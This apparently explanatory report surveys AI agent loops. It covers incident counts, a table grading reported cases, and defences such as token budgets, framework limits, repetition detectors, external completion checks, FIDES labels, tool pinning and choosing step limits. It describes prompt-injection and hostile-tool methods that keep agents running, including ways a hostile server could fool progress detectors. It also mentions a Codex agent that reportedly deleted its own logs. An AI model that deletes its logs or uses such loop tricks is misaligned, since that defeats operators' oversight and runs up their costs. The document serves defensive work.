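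Collections of incidents don't yet show how common such loops are. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) examined 7,246 publicly reported AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026 for the security company Cyera. They judged 344 relevant to businesses, and in 188 of those an AI system caused harm without an attacker. The text counts 19 cases of financial harm, including runaway API bills and endless cloud charges but also losses by trading agents. A chart on the same page gives ten, but the text is probably more reliable because its numbers add up to the stated total of 137 cases of real-world damage, while the chart's add up to 138.

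Loops can also fall under other headings, since Halamish and Tokarev class outages caused by runaway agents as disruption. Deletion, with 65 cases, was far more common than financial harm. They used a language model to clean and group the records, then reviewed them by hand. They warn that the collection favours dramatic incidents that became public, so a loop that adds $50 to a company's monthly bill would rarely appear in it.

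Halamish and Tokarev write that budgets and call limits could turn "a $47,000 incident into a $200 one". The $47,000 figure presumably comes from the four-agent story, so an uncertain number may have spread into research on the subject.

### Attacks, demonstrations and accidents

A confirmed attack requires evidence that someone deliberately used text or a tool to prolong an agent's run, and that an agent in real use looped as a result. A researcher's demonstration shows that this can happen, but under conditions the researcher chose. An accident has no known attacker and is reported by an identifiable investigator or victim. The remaining cases are unverified reports, which may be true but lack a firm source or enough detail to check.

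| Case | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023 | Planted text made the chatbot call a tool about ten times in one turn | Researcher's demonstration |
| OpenClaw, 2026 | A hostile skill put the agent through a long, needless procedure | Researcher's demonstration |
| Two agents in *Agents of Chaos*, 2026 | An outsider's request kept them exchanging messages | Researcher's demonstration |
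| Accounting agent | More than 15,000 calls, about $50,000 | Accident |
| Albergotti's Codex agent | Repeated reviews of the same data, just under $500 | Accident |
| Network-scanning agent | Duplicate cloud servers, $6,531 before a reduction | Accident |
| Four market-research agents | A conversation of 11 days, reportedly $47,000 | Unverified report |
| Codex agent with 826 child tasks | Fan-out, an estimated $78,000 | Unverified report |
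| CrewAI and LangGraph users | Agents that kept looping | Unverified report |

None of these cases is a confirmed attack. The demonstrations all used real products, but their effects were modest. The large bills resulted from accidents or appear in unverified reports.

Attackers do use injected text against deployed AI tools for purposes other than causing loops. In March 2026, Mandiant responded to numerous incidents linked to a group it calls UNC6780, which used prompt injection to manipulate coding assistants and security scanners. The group also stole credentials for AI services and proprietary data. Theft may feature more prominently in reports of attacks partly because stolen credentials are valuable to an attacker, whereas a loop usually only harms the victim. A tool provider that charges for each call would be an exception, since it would earn more from a longer run.

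Victims may also record an attack as an accident. Forcepoint, which ran the fan-out simulation, warns that existing security controls are unlikely to detect this kind of excessive use. Forcepoint researcher Jyotika Singh, quoted by TechRadar, writes that security teams rarely watch billing dashboards and that finance departments rarely review prompts or agent design. The people who notice the bill may never see the text that caused it.

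To tell an attack from an accident, an investigator would need the tool results that the agent read before each call, and the operator may not have kept them. If the agent can delete its own logs, as Cross claims the Codex agent did, even an operator who recorded everything could lose those results and have only the bill as evidence.

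## Detecting and stopping loops

An operator can stop a loop without knowing whether planted text or a faulty record caused it. A limit enforced by program code works in both cases, even if the model doesn't recognise the problem. Other defences need some judgement about what the agent is doing. For example, a repetition detector needs a rule for which calls count as repeated, and a person who approves calls must notice that something is wrong.

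### Limits on the whole run

An agent needs several limits because no single one stops every loop. A step limit can stop a long tool cycle, but a staged server requires a token limit, and fan-out requires a limit on tool calls. A time limit stops a run that mostly waits, and a spending limit covers tools that charge for each use.

Sub-agents and retries must count toward the same limit as the main agent, because nested limits multiply. If each has its own limit, an agent with ten turns that can call a ten-turn sub-agent on every turn may make 110 model calls. Hou and colleagues advise framework developers to provide default budgets that cover every path by which an agent can start again, and to warn about any path the budgets miss. They advise application developers to cap retries as well as turns, and to limit the size of the message history.

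A token limit should also be enforced before money is spent on a model call. In Bounded Autonomy, a defence built by Chen and colleagues, every model call passes through a gateway that counts the input tokens, adds the maximum reply length, and reserves the total. If 10,000 tokens remain, the gateway refuses a request with 8,000 input tokens and a reply of up to 4,000, because the total is 12,000. A program that counted tokens only after each call could exceed the limit by 2,000. If it sent ten such requests at once, each could pass the check individually, and together they could use 120,000 tokens.

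### Settings in agent frameworks

Popular frameworks already include limits, but their defaults differ.

| Framework | What the limit counts | Default number | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Model calls | None | The run ends |
| LangChain | Tool calls | None unless the developer sets one | The program blocks the tool, and the model decides when to end |
| LangGraph | Steps through the graph | Built in | The run stops with an error |
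| OpenAI Agents SDK | Turns | 10 in version 0.6.0 | The run stops with an error |

LangChain's two limits are optional, and a developer has to add them to an agent. *ModelCallLimitMiddleware* can count model calls within one run or across a thread, which is a conversation that may contain many runs. A per-thread count would catch two agents that keep restarting each other, as long as their messages stay in the same thread.

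The default response to too many tool calls is weak protection against a loop exploit. The program returns an error message for each blocked call and, according to LangChain, lets the model decide when to end the run. If injected text has led the model to continue, it could keep requesting the blocked tool, and every request would require another model call. The developer can choose a stricter setting that ends the run, or add a limit on model calls.

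Another weakness is when the count restarts. LangChain's JavaScript version defines a run as everything after the last human message, but some programs write such messages themselves. The NVIDIA assistant that Hou and colleagues examined, for example, adds a reminder in the user's role when the model returns nothing. In an agent with this limit, a similar reminder could reset the count without any human input.

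Retries after errors need their own cap. LangChain offers a component that turns a tool's failure into a message for the model instead of halting the run. This helps when the model can correct its request, but it would not have helped the accounting agent if no request could have formatted the damaged record.

LangGraph, LangChain's framework for building agents as graphs, has a step limit meant to prevent infinite loops, according to LangChain's *GraphRecursionError*. LangChain warns that complex graphs may reach the default limit naturally and shows how to raise the limit to 1,000. In a simple agent, the model call and the tool call are separate steps, so a limit of 1,000 allows about 500 rounds. With the growing history and prices used earlier, the input for those rounds would cost about $255 if the context window is large enough.

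OpenAI describes a handoff to another agent in its Agents SDK as continuing the same loop, so both agents share one allowance of turns. The default is ten turns, according to Tessl, which publishes third-party documentation for software packages. CrewAI calls its equivalent setting *max_iter*, according to Hou and colleagues.

The Model Context Protocol leaves the length of a run to the host program. A server that accepts ten calls a minute and answers each within a second complies with the protocol's rules on rate limits and timeouts but still allows 600 calls an hour.

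### Repetition detectors

A detector tries to stop a loop before it reaches the limit. The simplest kind looks for repeated calls to the same tool with the same arguments. For example, it might stop the agent at the third identical call among the last ten. Some legitimate agents would trigger this rule, such as one that checks every minute whether a long job has finished.

Detectors for near-identical calls first remove differences that don't matter, such as capitalization or argument order, and may then measure how similar the remaining text is. Other detectors ignore the arguments and look for cycles in the sequence of tool names. A progress detector checks whether anything useful, such as the number of failing tests, has changed over the last few steps.

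The table applies these detectors to four attacks. The entries follow from how each detector works and are not experimental results.

| Detector | Self-repeating result | Tool cycle | Staged server | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical calls | Catches it if the arguments stay the same | Usually misses it, because the model writes new arguments | Misses it if each stage needs a new input | Misses it, because every item is new |
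| Near-identical calls | Catches it | Catches laps with similar arguments | Often catches it | Misses it if the topics differ |
| Cycles of tool names | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it as one tool calling itself | Catches it, but normal research looks the same |
| No measurable progress | Catches it | Misses it if each lap adds work that counts as progress | Misses it if a higher stage number counts as progress | Misses it if a new page counts as progress |

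The detectors that miss the fewest loops also raise the most false alarms. For example, a coding agent that edits code, runs the tests and edits again is in a cycle, but it should continue as long as fewer tests fail each time. Combining the cycle detector with a measure of progress would solve this, but only if the measure uses data the attacker can't write. A hostile server can report any stage number, and it can add the current time to each result so that no two are the same.

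Detection can also come too late to save many tokens. A staged server that needs six calls will have used about half its tokens by the third call, the earliest point at which many detectors would react. A token limit set close to the tool's normal use would stop it during the first long input.

The gateway in Bounded Autonomy checks for identical calls, repeated errors and a lack of progress. It measures progress by changes in the business's own records, such as an order's status, rather than by what the agent or a tool reports. This works for agents that update records, but an agent that only looks things up may change nothing until it answers, so a lack of changes is weak evidence that it is stuck.

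### Checking completion outside the model

A completion check protects the decision to stop by having a program make it. When a customer-service agent has to cancel an order, for example, the program can look in the order database to see whether the order was cancelled. In Bounded Autonomy, the developer divides each supported kind of task into subtasks with completion conditions like this one, which the agent can't see or change. A tool result that contains the word "completed" doesn't affect the check.

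How the program uses the check matters as much as how accurate the check is. Chen and colleagues verify each subtask when the agent finishes it, before the next one can start, which prevents the agent from claiming success too early. Termination poisoning has the opposite effect and makes the agent carry on after it has finished. To prevent this, the program must run the check after every step and end the run as soon as the check passes. A check that can only block the agent from stopping would make a loop worse whenever its condition was wrong or impossible to meet.

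It is hard to write a stopping condition for open questions. A program can't verify a bridge's opening year, for example, unless it already has the year. It could stop the agent once three pages on different websites give the same answer, but an attacker might control several websites, and three legitimate pages can repeat the same error. This rule would at least end the search when the sources agree.

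Xu and colleagues propose a separate, sandboxed module that compares the agent's progress with objective criteria. They haven't validated this or their other suggestions against attackers who know about the defence. For safety, their own attack software simply caps the number of steps per trial.

### A test of combined defences

Bounded Autonomy is one of the few defences that researchers have tested directly against attacks on an agent's resources. Chen and colleagues tested it on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks, using Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The comparison agent had the same list of subtasks but none of the budgets, checks or recovery rules.

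Without an attack, the defence did not lower the overall success rate and added almost no tokens. With Qwen, the defended and undefended agents both completed 76% of tasks, and the defended one used 0.2% more tokens. With DeepSeek, success rose from 83% to 86% with the defence, and token use fell by 1.4%. Results for individual subjects varied more. On telecom tasks with Qwen, for instance, the defended agent used 9.1% more tokens.

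The next table shows the results with Qwen at the highest intensity of each attack.

| Attack | Tokens, undefended | Tokens, defended | Success, undefended | Success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 KiB of useless text in up to four tool results | 274,700 | 212,800 | 57% | 43% |
| 512 KiB of repetitive text in one result | 912,800 | 211,000 | 3 points above defended | 3 points below undefended |
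| Up to four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 43% | 48% |

The defence worked best against oversized results, where it cut token use by 76.9%. It cut token use by only 5.1% against the false errors, the attack closest to a loop, partly because that attack was weak. The errors raised the undefended agent's token use by 22% from 179,400 tokens without an attack, so even a perfect defence could have cut it by only about 18%. The defence removed about 96% of the tokens added by the oversized results, 65% of those added by the repeated useless text and 30% of those added by the errors.

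The error attack also ended on its own after at most four errors. A hostile server could return errors for as long as the agent kept calling it, and the defended agent's total budget would then matter much more than it did in this test. None of the three attacks used a tool cycle, a staged server or planted text about unfinished work. The results therefore support the budget as a way to contain large inputs, but they are weak evidence about whether the detectors can stop a loop that an attacker keeps going.

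### Marking where text came from

Some defences try to keep planted text from influencing the agent's decisions at all. Xu and colleagues suggest keeping trusted instructions separate from retrieved content and giving less weight to a web page's claims about progress. This is only a proposal, and it would still rely on the model to weigh the sources correctly.

Information-flow control enforces the separation with program code. Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, gives every piece of data a label such as "trusted" or "untrusted". Anything the model writes after reading untrusted text also counts as untrusted. Before making a consequential tool call, the program checks the labels and blocks the call if untrusted text could have influenced the choice.

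If this rule applied to every result, an agent could do little after opening its first web page. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables and gives the main model only the variables' names. The main model can pass a variable's contents to another tool without reading them. When it needs information from the contents, a second model with no tools reads them and returns an answer in a restricted format, such as yes or no.

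With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark. With GPT-4o and the same kind of enforcement, it completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent. These results do not measure whether the agents took extra steps.

FIDES would probably stop a self-repeating result, because the main model never receives the instruction to call again. A task is harder to protect when its next step depends on what a page contains. If the main model uses the second model to check whether a page establishes the bridge's opening year, the attacker only has to make the second model return "no". That one-bit answer can't carry a command, but it gives the main model a legitimate reason to search again.

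The guarantees also don't cover model calls. Costa and colleagues treat those as inconsequential and check their policies just before tool calls. They point out that a policy could depend on the agent's whole history of actions, so a developer could add a rule that blocks the 21st search. That rule would be an ordinary limit that works without the labels.

### Vetting and pinning tools

FIDES assumes that tool descriptions are honest, so it needs another defence against hostile ones. A company can review a server's descriptions before allowing the server, then pin them by storing a copy or a digital fingerprint of the approved text. If the server later sends a different description, the program blocks the tool until someone reviews the change.

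Pinning doesn't cover a tool's results. To catch a self-repeating result or a staged procedure, a reviewer would have to run the tool with typical requests and record how many calls and tokens it takes. A server could still return harmless results during the review and ones that cause loops later, so the program would also have to compare the counts in live use with the recorded ones.

*Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies tool descriptions that steer an agent even if it never chooses the tool. Several existing defences against prompt injection worked poorly against this attack. The paper's own defence, Tool-Guard, looks for calls that seem suspicious or don't fit the task and quarantines the tools involved. The agent can still use those tools, but their descriptions no longer influence its planning. Tool-Guard could therefore break a tool cycle that depends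 on hostile descriptions, but it has to recognise a suspicious call first, and the extra checks in a well-made cycle look like careful work.

### Approval by a person

In principle, a person who reviews every call can stop any of these loops, but reviewing the 781 calls in the fan-out example would take more than an hour at five seconds each. Costa and colleagues warn that constant requests for approval lead to confirmation fatigue, and many participants in Song and colleagues' study admitted to it.

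Approval works better when the program asks rarely and asks about the whole run. For instance, after 40 steps it could show the user the number of calls, the cost so far and the most frequently used tools. It is hard to tell from one call whether an agent is looping, but many users would notice that it had taken 40 steps and spent $2 trying to find the year a bridge opened. Calls with lasting effects, such as payments, still need separate approval.

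### Long runs and the choice of a limit

The main objection to limits is that useful agents now work for hours, and a low limit would stop them before they finish. A developer who keeps seeing good runs fail will raise the limit until it no longer protects against loops.

The objection is strongest against a single limit for all tasks. In Chen and colleagues' test, the undefended agent with Qwen averaged 277,000 tokens on telecom tasks and 6,100 on the simplest tasks. A limit of 300,000 would stop many normal telecom runs and still let an attacker multiply the token use of a simple task by 49. Setting a separate limit for each kind of task avoids much of this problem.

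A long task can also receive its budget in parts. Bounded Autonomy releases tokens for a subtask only after the program has verified the previous subtasks, and it grants each subtask's budget once, however often the agent retries. An agent can then work for hours as long as it keeps completing subtasks, while an agent stuck on one subtask runs out of tokens early. The whole run still has a fixed total budget.

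To choose the step limit, an operator can start from records of normal runs, of which there are 10,000 in this example. 95% finished within 20 steps, 99% within 40 and 99.9% within 100, and the longest took 180. Each normal run that the limit stops costs $5 in staff time. An attacked run continues until it reaches the limit, with the same growing history and prices as before. The last three columns add the cost of false stops to the cost of the attacked runs.

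| Limit in steps | Normal runs stopped | Largest input cost of one run | Total with 1 attacked run | With 10 | With 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | $0.58 | $2,501 | $2,506 | $2,558 |
| 40 | 100 | $1.96 | $502 | $520 | $696 |
| 100 | 10 | $10.90 | $61 | $159 | $1,140 |
| 200 | 0 | $41.80 | $42 | $418 | $4,180 |

The best limit falls from 200 steps to 100 and then to 40 as attacks become more common. The drop from 100 to 40 comes at about 50 attacked runs per 10,000 normal ones. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the real rate, so an operator might instead base the limit on the largest loss they could accept. They would also need a daily cap across all runs, because even with a limit of 40, a thousand attacked runs could cost $1,960.

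The records must come from runs that went well. If they include attacked runs, the attacker has helped to set the limit. Chen and colleagues use only complete, verified runs to estimate normal demand. They sort their *n* training tasks by how far each one's demand exceeded a baseline fitted on other tasks, then take the score at position

*ℓ* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉,

where *α* is the share of tasks they are willing to underestimate. The method refuses to give an answer if *ℓ* is greater than *n*. For *α* = 1% it therefore needs at least 99 tasks, and for 0.1% it needs 999. An operator with 50 recorded runs can't set a limit at the 99th percentile this way. Chen and colleagues add that their adjustment is empirical and doesn't guarantee the chosen error rate.

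### Resuming after a stop

A false stop costs much less if the agent can resume where it stopped. If resuming a run takes 50 cents of someone's time instead of $5, the best limit for ten attacked runs in the example drops from 100 steps to 40, and the total cost is about $70.

The OpenAI Agents SDK can resume an interrupted run from a saved state. Saving the full history is the simplest method, but it also saves any planted text, so a resumed agent may go back into the loop. Each extension also costs more than the last. In the example, the first 40 steps cost $1.96 and the next 40 cost $5.16. If every extension reset the step count, five rounds of 40 steps would cost as much as a single run of 200.

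To recover a run, Bounded Autonomy builds a new context from verified records and leaves out any results that the gateway has isolated. It keeps completed actions and doesn't repeat them. If an action's outcome is unknown, such as a payment whose confirmation got lost, the program must check the actual state before it allows another attempt. All recovery attempts in a run share one token reserve and one limit on attempts, and neither resets.

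Chen and colleagues compared the defence with and without recovery, averaging over all intensities of each attack. Recovery raised task success from 21% to 58% under the repeated useless text, from 23% to 64% under the oversized results, and from 31% to 55% under the false errors. The attacks used between 19% and 39% of the recovery reserve. A hard stop alone would have saved tokens but left many more tasks unfinished.

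When a stopped run can't resume, the program can ask the model for an answer without letting it call any more tools. This sometimes works, as it did when researchers forced Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer instead of using its broken search tool again. The program should also tell the user that the agent reached its limit, since the search may have been incomplete.
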